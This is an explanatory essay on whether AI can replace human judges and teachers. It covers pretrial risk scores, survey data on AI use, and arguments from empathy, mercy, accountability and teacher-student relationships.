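# Why human judgement in courts and schools cannot simply be replaced by AI: the arguments, the evidence and the safeguards

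## What judges and teachers decide, and where AI is already used

Judges and teachers make decisions about other people, and many of those decisions call for judgement. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and how long a sentence should last. A teacher decides how to explain fractions to a child who has not understood two earlier explanations, and whether an essay earns a B or a C. Both jobs now involve software. By the 1990s, courts and probation services had scoring formulas that estimated a person's risk of reoffending. Language models followed in the 2020s. These AI systems learn from very large amounts of text and can read documents, answer questions and write out reasons. People disagree about how many decisions such systems should take over, and their views largely depend on which part of the job they have in mind.

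### What the two jobs consist of

A criminal case involves at least five tasks. The judge or a jury finds the facts, such as who was driving and whether a witness is lying. The judge interprets what a statute or an earlier ruling requires on those facts. At bail hearings, and often again at sentencing and parole, the court predicts whether the person will come back for trial or offend again. After a conviction, the judge chooses a sentence. The judge also gives reasons, which the losing side can read and a higher court can check.

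Discretion is the freedom to choose among several lawful or acceptable outcomes. Judges have the most discretion at sentencing, where the law may allow anything from probation to several years in prison. Finding facts also takes judgement, since witnesses lie and forget, but it is not discretion, because a question such as whether the defendant was in the car has only one correct answer. Interpreting a statute falls in between, with more discretion when the wording is vague, though lawyers have long disagreed about how much. A prediction about what a defendant will do if released is also right or wrong, but the court finds out only later, and may never find out if the defendant stays in jail.

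*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, distinguishes prediction from decision. A program's forecast depends only on what the file records, such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge's forecast also depends on things the judge can see but the file lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and on noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner in the dock. The judge then decides, and may also weigh retribution or the need to deter others. Even a perfect forecast of the defendant's conduct would therefore not determine the sentence.

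One judge quoted in Village, an Irish magazine, lets an assistant do research and draw up a chronology, but then goes back to the cases and the original documents and writes every word of the judgment. Another said that judges get the job because they can see when "logic is taking you in a direction that you shouldn't be going".

Teaching divides up less neatly. A teacher explains the material, diagnoses misunderstandings, motivates pupils, grades their work and keeps order. Diagnosis resembles fact-finding, because a pupil either believes that a bigger denominator makes a bigger fraction or does not. Grading an essay involves some discretion, unlike grading an arithmetic test. Teachers have a great deal of discretion in choosing explanations, encouraging pupils and dealing with disruption, and they seldom have to write down their reasons. There is no formal appeal against a badly chosen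 explanation. But a teacher usually sees the same pupil the next day and can try something else, a chance that a sentencing judge rarely gets.

Institutions control discretion partly by choosing between rules and standards. A rule fixes the outcome once the facts are known, while a standard leaves the outcome to judgement. In law, a speed limit is a rule, and the duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. In a school, "late essays lose ten marks" is a rule, and "award high marks for a clear, well-supported argument" is a standard. Rules make outcomes predictable but fit unusual cases badly, such as an essay that is late because of a funeral. Under a standard, a teacher can allow for the funeral, but two teachers may treat the same pupil differently.

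Conventional software applies rules easily but standards poorly, because a programmer would have to spell out in advance everything that counts as reasonable. A language model can answer as fluently under a standard as under a rule, whether or not the answer is sound. Risk scores replace part of a standard, such as whether a person is too dangerous to release, with arithmetic.

### How a risk score is built

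A risk score is a number, computed from a person's record and age, that estimates the chance of rearrest or of missing court. US courts use one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), when deciding on release before trial, and its formula is public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists nine factors, covering the defendant's age, the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, past jail or prison sentences and missed court dates. The tool does not use race, ethnicity or geography. It also excludes housing, employment, mental health and drug use, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019).

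The PSA gives separate results for failure to appear in court, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity, each based on its own selection of the factors and its own points. For example, a 21-year-old man is under arrest for a non-violent offence. He already has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, missed one court date last year and has never served time. His points for new criminal activity add up as follows.

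| Factor | Points available | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | 1 |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 |
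| Total | 13 | 7 |

He gets 4 out of 7 points on the scale for failure to appear, two of them for the missed court date. A conversion table turns each of these totals into a score from 1 to 6. The points for violence determine only whether a flag is present or absent. A 23-year-old with the same record would have 5 points for new criminal activity instead of 7. The pending charge counts three times as much as a felony conviction would, although, as Stanford Law School points out, a pending charge may never end in a conviction.

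To set the weights, the tool's designers collected 1.5 million records of past cases from nearly 300 places, according to APPR (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research), an initiative that helps courts adopt the PSA. They could use only about half, because in the other cases the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome. The designers apparently rounded the results to whole numbers so that court staff could add them easily.

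A score does not by itself release or detain anyone. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that each locality must first write a matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release, and that judges weigh the result along with other information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that statistics cannot settle whether a 35% chance of rearrest counts as "high risk", because that is a choice about values. In practice, setting such thresholds in a matrix moves some discretion from judges to the officials who write it.

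COMPAS, the best-known rival to the PSA, is made by a private company, Equivant, which discloses little about how it works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum, much like the PSA's. Most of these tools use older statistical methods, though public debate often treats them as advanced AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that relies on machine learning, in which a program derives the form of the relationship from the data. All these scores predict better than chance but far from perfectly.

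### Language models, tutors and grading software

Courts use language models for a different sort of work, mostly with documents. HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts in England and Wales, is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation, according to its plan (HMCTS, 2026). In the United States, the big legal research services have built language models into the databases that judges and their clerks already search.

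Schools use a more varied set of AI tools. AI tutors, which now usually run on language models, teach students through dialogue and exercises. Older adaptive learning systems choose each exercise based on how the pupil did on the last one. A 2023 RAND study, summarised in Idaho Education News' *Most teachers used AI and saved six hours of work a week*, found that the AI tools teachers used most included adaptive systems such as i-Ready and Khan Academy. It also found chatbots, automated grading and lesson-plan generators in use. Early-warning software, the closest thing in a school to a risk score, uses attendance, marks and disciplinary records to flag pupils who seem likely to fail or drop out.

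### From assistance to replacement

AI can contribute to a decision at several levels. At the least intrusive level, it finds information, such as earlier cases for a judge or reading passages at the right level for a teacher. At the next level, it drafts a routine order or a school report, which a person then edits. At a further level, it recommends the outcome, such as release, a sentence or a grade. Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), said in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *What a difference a year makes* that judges in China already routinely use AI in sentencing.

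The next step beyond recommendation is for the machine to decide and a person to review the decision. "Human in the loop" is the usual term for an arrangement in which a person must review or make a decision that an AI system has prepared. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The value of the review depends on how often the reviewer really checks, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes those checks less frequent.

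Finally, the machine may decide alone. For courts this remains largely a thought experiment. Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state language model, "Judge.AI", applies them. Citizens can type in what they plan to do and learn beforehand exactly how the system would rule. The law is perfectly predictable, and the country needs no case law, judges or lawyers. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a statute and little else, ought to welcome such a system but will not.

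For years, schools have let software make small decisions without a teacher's approval. Adaptive programs choose a pupil's next problem, and machines score multiple-choice tests. Hardly anyone objects, presumably because a poorly chosen exercise wastes only a few minutes.

### How common the use is

The best figures for judges come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Northwestern University and their partners. In December 2025, they wrote to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges they had identified, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Of those who replied, just over 60% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never did. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, which does not account for the possibility that judges with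 strong views on AI were more likely to answer.

The 60% figure is uncertain because, when the researchers asked what judges used AI for, 51% said they did not use it in their work at all, including fifteen who had just reported using one of the listed tools. Some may have forgotten an occasional search, or may not think of a research database as AI. The most common tool was the AI feature in Westlaw, a legal research service, which 38.4% had used; 28.6% had used ChatGPT. The answers are a year old, so the share now may well be higher.

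The judges mostly used AI for assistance. Thirty percent used it for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Of the 110 judges, five said it informed their decisions, two said they used it to draft documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions. Assistance can still affect the decision itself. One respondent had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Such false content, presented as fact, is called a hallucination.

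Brazil seems to be moving faster. Using National Council of Justice data, Motta (2026) reports in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* that judges' use of AI there has risen sharply, but only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose it.

In Gallup figures from October 2026, 59% of US schoolteachers and other educators had used AI tools in the previous year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that use has held steady over the past year, after a jump in 2025. Teachers, like judges, mostly use AI for preparatory work. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) of 545 US teachers, 69% of those who had used AI for work made quizzes, study guides or other materials with it. Only 15% of those users, or about one in eleven of all the teachers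 surveyed, used it for grading or written feedback, and three quarters of all the teachers never used it during lessons. The pattern is similar in Britain, where 54% of teachers use AI to plan lessons and 11% use it in live teaching (Wespieser, *From novelty to normal*).

### The positions in dispute

Some people want humans to keep making the decisions, however capable AI becomes. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that AI lacks the empathy judging requires (Irish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). Others would let machines decide wherever they do it better. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, contends that if software could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, and were secure against hacking, society should in principle accept it as a judge.

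Official policy mostly lies between the two, with AI assisting while a person decides. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the judges of England and Wales issued in October 2026, commits them to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". The idea of replacement has less support in schools, at least among teachers. Ipsos found that 20% of US teachers expect AI eventually to reduce the need for teachers, and 68% do not.

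## The case for keeping judges human

Sir Geoffrey Vos said at the Old Bailey in February 2026 that "human judges must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives" (New Law Journal, *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age*, 2026). He holds this view even though he expects machines to judge at least as reliably as people do. In a lecture in Sydney six months later, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he predicted that litigants would come to trust machine-made decisions once these had proved as reliable as human ones.

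Many opponents of AI judges doubt that the technology is capable enough. Razmetaeva (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the end of justice*, argues that AI cannot truly understand the law, justify its decisions properly or balance rights and interests. These objections hold only while AI has these failings. Other arguments for human judges would apply even to a machine without failings, and some people make both kinds of argument without distinguishing between them.

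### Empathy

Lord Sumption thinks AI lacks one of the most important qualities of a judge, the ability to empathise with people, "with their aspirations, their failings and their follies". In his *Daily Telegraph* article, which Scottish Legal News summarises, he says that a judge's impressions and moral and emotional response matter. He accepts that AI can help a judge work through the many documents in a complex fraud case, provided someone checks its work for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity" as well as accuracy.

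Empathy can help a judge find out what happened. In the biblical story, two women claim the same baby, and Solomon proposes to cut it in half. One woman would rather lose the baby than see it die, so Solomon concludes that she is the mother and gives it to her. He could only conclude this because he knew how a mother would feel. Empathy also affects what a judge does once the facts are clear. A judge who can imagine what eviction means to a family may give them another month to find somewhere to live. Roy Ferguson, a private judge in family and civil cases, has both uses in mind when he says in *Judged by an Algorithm*, an article in the American Bar Association's magazine, that AI fails on credibility, empathy and mercy.

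But people tend to empathise more with those who resemble them or speak well, so an honest defendant who mumbles at the floor may get less sympathy than a practised liar. Sympathy for one side can also harm the other. Giving the family an extra month hurts the landlord, who may be a widow living on the rent. A defender of Sumption can answer that a good judge empathises with both sides, and that appeals and the duty to give reasons keep favouritism in check. To test how well judges manage this, researchers have begun varying how sympathetic a party appears to judges and to language models.

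It is also unclear whether a judge has to feel anything. If empathy matters because it leads to accurate findings and humane sentences, a program that reached the same findings and sentences without feeling would do just as well. Language models have been trained on the story of Solomon and many other stories about jealousy, grief and fear, and they can often infer what a frightened witness probably meant. Anyone who argues that a judge must feel empathy has to explain how the feeling benefits a defendant if the sentence would be the same without it.

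### Cases the rule did not foresee

Legislators cannot anticipate every case. Graham Zellick, a law professor with long judicial experience, recalls cases in which the legally "right answer" risked grave injustice, according to New Law Journal's *What judging really demands* (2026).

Suppose a statute says that anyone who supplies a prescription opioid must go to prison for three years. Legislators passed it to stop people selling pills. A retired nurse with no criminal record gives two of her own tablets to a neighbour who has broken a hip in a snowstorm and has waited six hours for an ambulance. She admits it, and the words of the statute plainly cover what she did, so a judge without discretion must send her to prison for three years.

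If the statute instead allowed any sentence up to three years, the judge could ask what the punishment was for. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, lists the usual aims: retribution in proportion to the wrong, deterrence, protection of the public and rehabilitation. None of these aims justifies prison here. The nurse did little wrong, and imprisoning her would not deter drug dealers. She is no danger to anyone and has no criminal habit to reform, so the judge could let her go with a warning.

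Most sentencing is harder than this because, as Donohue says, the aims only occasionally support the same sentence. Suppose the nurse had also sold tablets to two strangers to pay her rent. Retribution and deterrence would then favour some time in custody, while rehabilitation would favour help with her debts. The statute does not specify how much weight each aim should get, and defenders of judicial discretion want the person who has heard her case to decide.

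Americans had much the same argument long before language models existed. The federal Sentencing Guidelines, written in the 1980s, at first bound judges to a detailed scheme of punishments. Donohue finds that critics disliked them because they removed human discretion entirely. The Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. The critics were objecting to rules written by a committee of people, which suggests that the argument is really for standards over rules. But a language model can apply standards too, and given the nurse's file and the four aims, a current model would very probably recommend the warning.

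So defenders of human judges need a further reason why a person should do the weighing. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out in the ABA Journal article that judges take account of social, moral, policy and political considerations while writing opinions that satisfy the legal community. He would not expect AI judges to do this, but that is a prediction about performance, which could turn out to be wrong as models improve.

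Some philosophers regard discretion itself as the problem. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems can make people freer and more equal. They draw on theories that define freedom as the absence of domination by others, and equality as the absence of hierarchy. The nurse who meets a lenient judge goes home, but a stricter judge might have jailed her. Either way, her freedom depends on another person's will.

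An automated system would also leave the nurse subject to people who will never meet her, the officials or engineers who choose its weights. But they would at least have to choose the same weights for everyone, and they could publish them in advance. Sparks and Jayaram therefore have the stronger argument on predictability, although discretion is most useful in the cases nobody predicted.

### Mercy and trading places

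Mercy is leniency that a person does not deserve. Suppose a drug dealer deserves three years in prison for selling hundreds of tablets, and his son dies a week before the sentencing. The death does not make his crime any less serious, so a judge who gives him two years is showing mercy. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an account of a lecture by the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, argues that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved, so legal rules cannot fully explain it.

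Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, another legal scholar, link mercy to role-reversibility, the idea that whoever judges others should be open to judgment in turn. A judge who sentences a drunk driver could later be tried for the same offence, but a program can never be a defendant. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), they argue that this creates a duty to keep certain kinds of judgment human, even if machines come to produce better results by every measure. They trace the idea through philosophers of criminal justice from Anaximander to Seneca. They conclude that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate".

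A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars write about new work they admire, praises the pair's original article, *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, for highlighting the dangers of automating judgment. According to the review, many legal scholars now treat standardisation through software and data as an ideal.

Mercy might resist automation because neither a fixed rule nor random choice can produce it. If programmers tell a system to take a year off the sentence of any bereaved defendant, every bereaved defendant becomes entitled to that year, and it is no longer mercy. Shortening sentences at random would be a lottery. Human judges face the same difficulty, since a judge who spares one bereaved dealer and not the next has treated like cases differently, while sparing both begins to make a rule. The law school's account of Brennan-Marquez's lecture is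 also more cautious than the 2023 article. It describes the merciful side of judgment as "far harder to automate", not impossible, and raises the question of whether the human element is worth preserving, given people's own bias and error.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a more damaging objection. He agrees that role-reversibility is necessary while humans do the judging, but he regards it as a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. If the purpose is to restrain cruelty, for example, legislators who are themselves subject to the criminal law could cap the sentences that a machine may impose. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez need an end that no such arrangement could achieve, and their best candidate is mercy, so much of their case depends on the claim that mercy cannot be automated.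 The idea that a judge could be in the defendant's place also has a practical weakness, because a well-paid judge is rather unlikely ever to face the charges most common in criminal courts.

### Reasons and responsibility

Judges also have to explain their decisions. The philosophers Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), describe giving reasons as central to the job. A losing party has to be able to follow the reasoning to challenge it, and an opaque model provides only an output. They admit that courts already tolerate some secrecy, since juries deliberate in private and judges do not explain every ruling. But in those cases people can be fairly sure that the procedure was trustworthy, and they can say who was responsible. Tim Wu, a law professor, makes a similar point in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books. He compares robotic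 justice to using a broken website, where no human is accountable for the failure.

The part of this argument that concerns reasons is weaker now that language models can write pages of reasons on request. It applies better to a secret risk formula. In a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2025), Vos says there is little doubt that AI will be able to reach reasoned decisions in countries that are experimenting with it in their courts. A losing party could appeal against such a judgment on the usual grounds, such as that it misread a statute or ignored a witness. A person could hear the appeal, and Vos asks whether the law should guarantee a final appeal to a human judge in every case.

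The reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. The same is true of people, and judges sometimes write very little. Donohue calls the judge "quite nearly the same black box" as the algorithm. He points out that US federal judges need only note that they considered each relevant factor, without explaining the sentence in depth, and that a higher court will overturn the sentence only for an abuse of discretion.

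Responsibility is a stronger point, although judges are less accountable than it implies. Tamez and Symons themselves list security of tenure and immunity from lawsuits over official acts among a judge's usual protections. Judges can lose their posts for corruption or serious misconduct, but an honest mistake seldom leads to anything worse for them than a reversal on appeal. By contrast, officials could correct a faulty program in every courtroom at once.

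The central control that lets a government correct a program in every court also lets it misuse the program. A government that wanted harsher sentences for protesters would have to persuade or replace hundreds of human judges, but it might need to alter only one program. Courts are independent partly because so many people would have to give way. This is a good reason to be wary of a single state system, even if it is accurate when introduced. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos thinks an AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that some disagree.

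Judges are also answerable to their colleagues. Legal Cheek, a legal news site, reports that one judge told researchers how the members of the court meet after a hearing to discuss what they think and why. "We can't have a room of robots doing that," the judge said. Tamez and Symons call the useful part of such conversations "collegial pushback". A judge feels some pressure to think again when a respected colleague urges it, but can easily ignore advice from a program. This is a sound objection to AI advisers but a weaker one to AI judges, because several models can criticise one another's drafts, and a court could measure whether that reduces mistakes.

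### Legitimacy and dignity

Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, believes that the social contract entitles people to a human decision. He said they want a person, not a bot, to be "struggling through the difficulties of a case". Thomas Simmons of South Dakota quotes this remark in ABA Journal's *Letters From Our Readers* and asks why people would still want this if a machine's decision were at least as correct. He answers that judges suffer to some degree with the person who loses, and with the real possibility of being wrong, while AI never struggles.

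It might matter that a judge feels the weight of a decision, even when the feeling doesn't change the sentence. Someone facing ten years in prison may reasonably want the decision to have weighed on somebody. But the judge's distress doesn't shorten the prison term, and a busy judge with forty cases may not struggle much with any of them.

Sumption also believes that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human. Herbert Dixon, a retired judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, agrees that public acceptance is the biggest obstacle for now. In the ABA Journal, he predicts that acceptance will grow gradually, probably starting with short proceedings on documents alone, in which nobody has to judge whether a witness is telling the truth.

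The little evidence available comes from small disputes. Vos notes that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without human intervention, which he takes as a sign that people happily accept some machine-made decisions. The Nation (2026) cites reports that litigants in Beijing accept 98% of AI rulings without an appeal. Hearings in those cases last 37 minutes, and the cases take an average of 40 days from registration to resolution. These figures don't test Sumption's prediction well, because people may drop a dispute either because the decision seemed fair or because the sum was too small to fight over. A proper test would give people the same unwelcome ruling, tell some that it came from a judge and others that it came from a machine, and compare how fair they thought it was. Even then, answers about an imaginary case might not predict how a convicted defendant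 would react.

Vos says that a machine can reach a conclusion in seconds, while people need days or months to understand and accept it. He expects them to keep needing trained people who can explain a decision slowly. The person explaining a decision would not have to be the one who made it.

People may also accept AI judges too easily. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) contrasts "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice", which favours standardisation. AI offers efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality, so its use encourages people to value codified justice more, which in turn makes AI seem better suited to the courts. The law itself may change as a result. One of the paper's examples is murder, which some laws define partly by whether the killer had a "malignant heart". If machines handled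 the measurable parts of a case cheaply and well, debating that question would begin to seem like a waste of time, and legislators might remove the requirement from the definition.

Re and Solow-Niederman also fear that law will become harder to understand and that people will lose interest in it, for example if machines replace juries and citizens no longer take part in trials. Comparing human judges with machines could also disillusion the public about the judges. They concede that some of this might be deserved, since robes and solemn courtrooms can hide arbitrary decisions. They would prefer government to play a bigger role in shaping the market for AI justice, well short of a ban.

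Tamez and Symons examine how AI could affect the standing of judges. They distinguish the dignity that every human being has, which no technology can reduce, from the dignity of an office, which depends on how its holder behaves and how others respond. Someone who spits near an off-duty judge without recognising her offends her as a person but does not affect her standing as a judge. They argue that a judge who merely oversees a machine's outputs loses standing, because people respected her for her reasoning and independence. Yet if she rejects the outputs, she may look defensive or irrational. They want AI in court to provide explanations for its outputs and only to assist judges.

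They also raise the objection that some loss of status for judges would be acceptable if it meant fewer people in prison and fairer outcomes. They reply partly that today's tools offer too few benefits to justify that loss, an argument that will weaken as the tools improve. They add that weakening the judiciary's dignity damages institutions on which everyone relies. That may be so, but protecting judges' prestige would be a poor reason to keep someone in jail whom a better system would have released.

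### A machine that never erred

If a machine never misread a statute, believed a liar or cited a nonexistent case, Razmetaeva's objections would no longer apply, and neither would Ferguson's point about credibility. Sumption's case would lose any part that rests on the quality of decisions. Public distrust would probably fade too, though perhaps slowly. The argument from mercy is harder to assess, because it is not obvious what would count as an error when no fact about the bereaved dealer makes a two-year sentence correct and a three-year sentence a mistake.

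*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* warns against looking only at the decisions a system makes, because two systems could reach identical verdicts and still affect society differently. The arguments from role-reversibility, Schlegel's social contract and the danger of central control therefore still apply even if software reaches the same verdicts as judges. In a speech on AI in civil cases, Lord Briggs (2026) likewise separates "the democratic question" about judges' use of AI from whether the tools are useful.

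In an earlier speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Vos warned that people may become unable to check what a machine decides, and that human thinking would then have little influence on the law of the future. This argument grows stronger as machines improve. Van Grunsven (2026) raises a related concern in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*. She argues that law can help people notice wrongs they had overlooked, and that AI in the courts threatens this process. Legislatures could still change the law, but they would do so without judges who had met the hard cases in person.

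Vos's solution is to let people choose a machine, while keeping the right to a human decision for anyone who has not given fully informed consent. He expects many to choose the machine if it offers a decision in minutes at little or no cost, when a judge's decision would take months or years. He suggests starting with largely arithmetical questions, such as damages for personal injury or the value of shares. Requiring consent respects the individual litigant, but it does not address Vos's worry about the future of the law. If nearly everyone chose the machine, human judges would decide too few cases to develop the law much further.

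The remaining arguments also have a drawback. If a machine convicted fewer innocent people than judges and juries do, keeping human courts would mean sending some people to prison who would otherwise have gone free. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez accept in principle that certain judgments should stay human even then, though someone wrongly convicted by a human court might well disagree.

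## The case for keeping teachers human

In a 2023 TED talk, Sal Khan, founder of the online learning organisation Khan Academy, promised that every student on the planet could soon have an AI tutor. Punya Mishra, who studies technology and education, thinks such promises depend on a mistaken picture of teaching. His *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?* (2026), written for Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, describes a picture in which pupils learn by receiving information the teacher already has, and the teacher is only a "delivery system". If that were right, he says, a tireless tutor available at any hour would obviously be an improvement.

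In *The Mirror and the Black Box*, a column with Danah Henriksen, Mishra (2026) contrasts this with learning as apprenticeship, "the slow and difficult process of becoming". Apprenticeship is only a different metaphor without an account of what the apprentice gets from the master. People who want to keep teachers human usually mention recognition, motivation, moral formation and judgement about individual children.

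### Noticing a pupil

Mishra's example is Mrs Sehgal, who taught him science in New Delhi when he was in fourth grade. She noticed that the subject interested him and told his mother. He began to see himself as someone who could be a scientist, and this influenced his later choices.

Software could have detected the same interest and sent his mother a message, but the message might have meant less. In his column, Mishra calls AI's fluency, helpfulness and deference "hollow signals" because they do not carry the information they would if they came from a person. Mrs Sehgal had many pupils and little time, so the boy could see from her effort that she thought he was unusual. A child learns very little from the praise of a program that encourages everybody without effort. Its designers could make the praise rarer and more accurate, but a child might still care less about it than about a teacher's.

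Education International's *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education* quotes Ben Gomes, Google's chief technologist for learning, as saying he knows nobody who was truly "unlocked" by a book alone. He says it was almost always a person, usually a teacher, who made them feel that they mattered.

These memories come from people who did well, and children whom no teacher noticed seldom grow up to write essays about it. Mishra says he does not know what Mrs Sehgal saw in him, and she may have seen nothing in another child in the same class.

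### Why pupils make the effort

An AI tutor can't help pupils who don't use it, and Khan admitted this year that most students were not using his, according to *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher* (Korchevskyi, 2026). Korchevskyi, who founded a network of schools in Ukraine, recalls a shabby young man who offered to do any job to pay for a course. He finished the course, later taught at the school, and credited teachers who had believed in him and kept him from dropping out. He was evidently very determined before he met them, so he is an odd example of a student who needed motivating.

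The blog aiczar claims that students often work because they respect their teacher or want to belong, even when the subject does not fascinate them. Katelynn Petersen, a tutor quoted in the newsletter Future IQ, says she spends only 20% of her time teaching maths, with 40% going to building confidence and 40% to remembering to ask about things like the novel a student is writing. A chatbot with a memory could also ask about the novel, but the student would know that nobody was waiting to read it.

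Adding human support does not always improve learning. The newsletter Edtech Insiders describes a case in which it raised engagement with a learning tool by 71% to 80%, but pupils still used the tool too little and their reading did not improve.

Encouragement also has to come at the right moment. Allison Littlejohn, a professor at Singapore's National Institute of Education, writes in NTU's *Don’t let AI change what it means to teach* (2026) that a challenge can set back a pupil who lacks confidence, even one who understands the material. She believes that such a pupil needs nurturing first, and that AI cannot tell when the pupil is ready. For example, a boy may get every long division right on paper and still freeze when asked to do one at the board. Judging by his marks alone, he should move on, but a teacher who sees his face may give him another day of easy problems.

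A study of university teachers led by Littlejohn in the first weeks of the 2020 lockdown found that some could no longer tell who was following when students turned their cameras off. This is good evidence that teachers use faces and voices, but weaker evidence that software can't, because models that process live speech and video already have access to some of the same cues. Like many objections to AI judges, her objection to AI teachers may not last.

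Glazer (2026), a former high school teacher who now trains teachers, argues that AI is already damaging the relationships on which learning depends, whatever its effect on performance. How much this matters depends on how much those relationships contribute to learning, which researchers have tried to measure.

### What the studies found

In *Teacher-Student Relationships and Student Outcomes*, Emslander, Holzberger and colleagues (2025) combined 26 meta-analyses, each a statistical summary of many studies, covering about 2.64 million pupils. Pupils with better relationships with their teachers also had higher achievement, motivation and well-being, and behaved better. The links were about equally strong for all eight groups of outcomes, and stronger for older pupils than for younger pupils.

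But teachers may get on better with children who already work hard and behave. Studies that follow the same pupils over time help a little to test this, because they show whether the good relationship came before or after the hard work and good behaviour. Di Lisio, Halty and colleagues (2025) reviewed such studies in *The longitudinal associations between teacher-student relationships and school outcomes* and concluded that a good relationship may protect pupils, especially vulnerable ones, against disengagement and underachievement.

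A better test comes from teachers who move up a grade and meet some of last year's pupils again, usually without anyone having planned it. Wedenoja, Papay and Kraft (2022), in *Second Time's the Charm?*, studied these repeat matches in Tennessee. Their data covered 1.3 million students, according to Teacher magazine's *Being taught by the same teacher twice*. Having the same teacher again raised achievement and reduced absences, truancy and suspensions. The academic gain was about 2% of a standard deviation, according to NCTQ, a US research group. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to just under the 51st. The benefit is small, but a school can get it for almost nothing by changing the timetable.

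The Tennessee result also has two possible explanations. The pupil may work harder for a familiar teacher, or the teacher may know more about what that pupil finds difficult. If the second is right, software might do better than people, since an AI tutor could keep the same child's records from age five to eighteen.

The best evidence that teachers affect pupils in ways test scores don't measure comes from North Carolina. In *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, Jackson (2019) used records of about 574,000 ninth-graders. He combined each pupil's absences, suspensions, grades and promotion to tenth grade into a behaviour index. He then estimated separately how much each English or maths teacher improved test scores and behaviour, compared with what pupils' earlier records and backgrounds predicted. To avoid bias, he rated teachers on their results in other years.

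About 82% of the pupils graduated from high school on time. A teacher one standard deviation better than average at raising test scores increased a pupil's chance of doing so by 0.12 percentage points, while a teacher equally far above average at improving behaviour increased it by 1.46 points, about twelve times as much. The two abilities often did not go together. Among the third of teachers who improved behaviour least, nearly 40% were above average at raising test scores. Jackson (2018) reports in the journal version of *What Do Test Scores Miss?* that using both measures more than doubled the variation in teachers' long-run effects that he could predict.

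The index includes grades, which a teacher can raise by marking generously, so Jackson warns against attaching rewards to it. He compared teachers with other teachers, so his results can't show that software would do worse. But they do show that a trial comparing an AI tutor with a teacher on test scores alone could miss most of the teacher's effect on whether pupils finish school.

### Forming a person

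The philosopher Gert Biesta argues that better measurement would still leave out the main question of what the school is trying to achieve. In *What is Education For?*, he says that students should learn something, for a reason and from someone. He gives education three purposes. Qualification provides knowledge and skills. Socialisation introduces children to traditions and ways of doing things, such as those of a profession or a religion. "Subjectification", his own term, concerns whether children come to act with initiative and responsibility instead of being acted on by others.

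The purposes of education can conflict. Paying pupils for good marks may raise their marks but teach them a bad reason to work. Homework may do little for attainment and still be worth setting, because it makes a child take responsibility for a task unsupervised. Biesta concludes that research cannot show "what works" until someone has decided what it should work for, and that the teacher must keep making this decision for each pupil.

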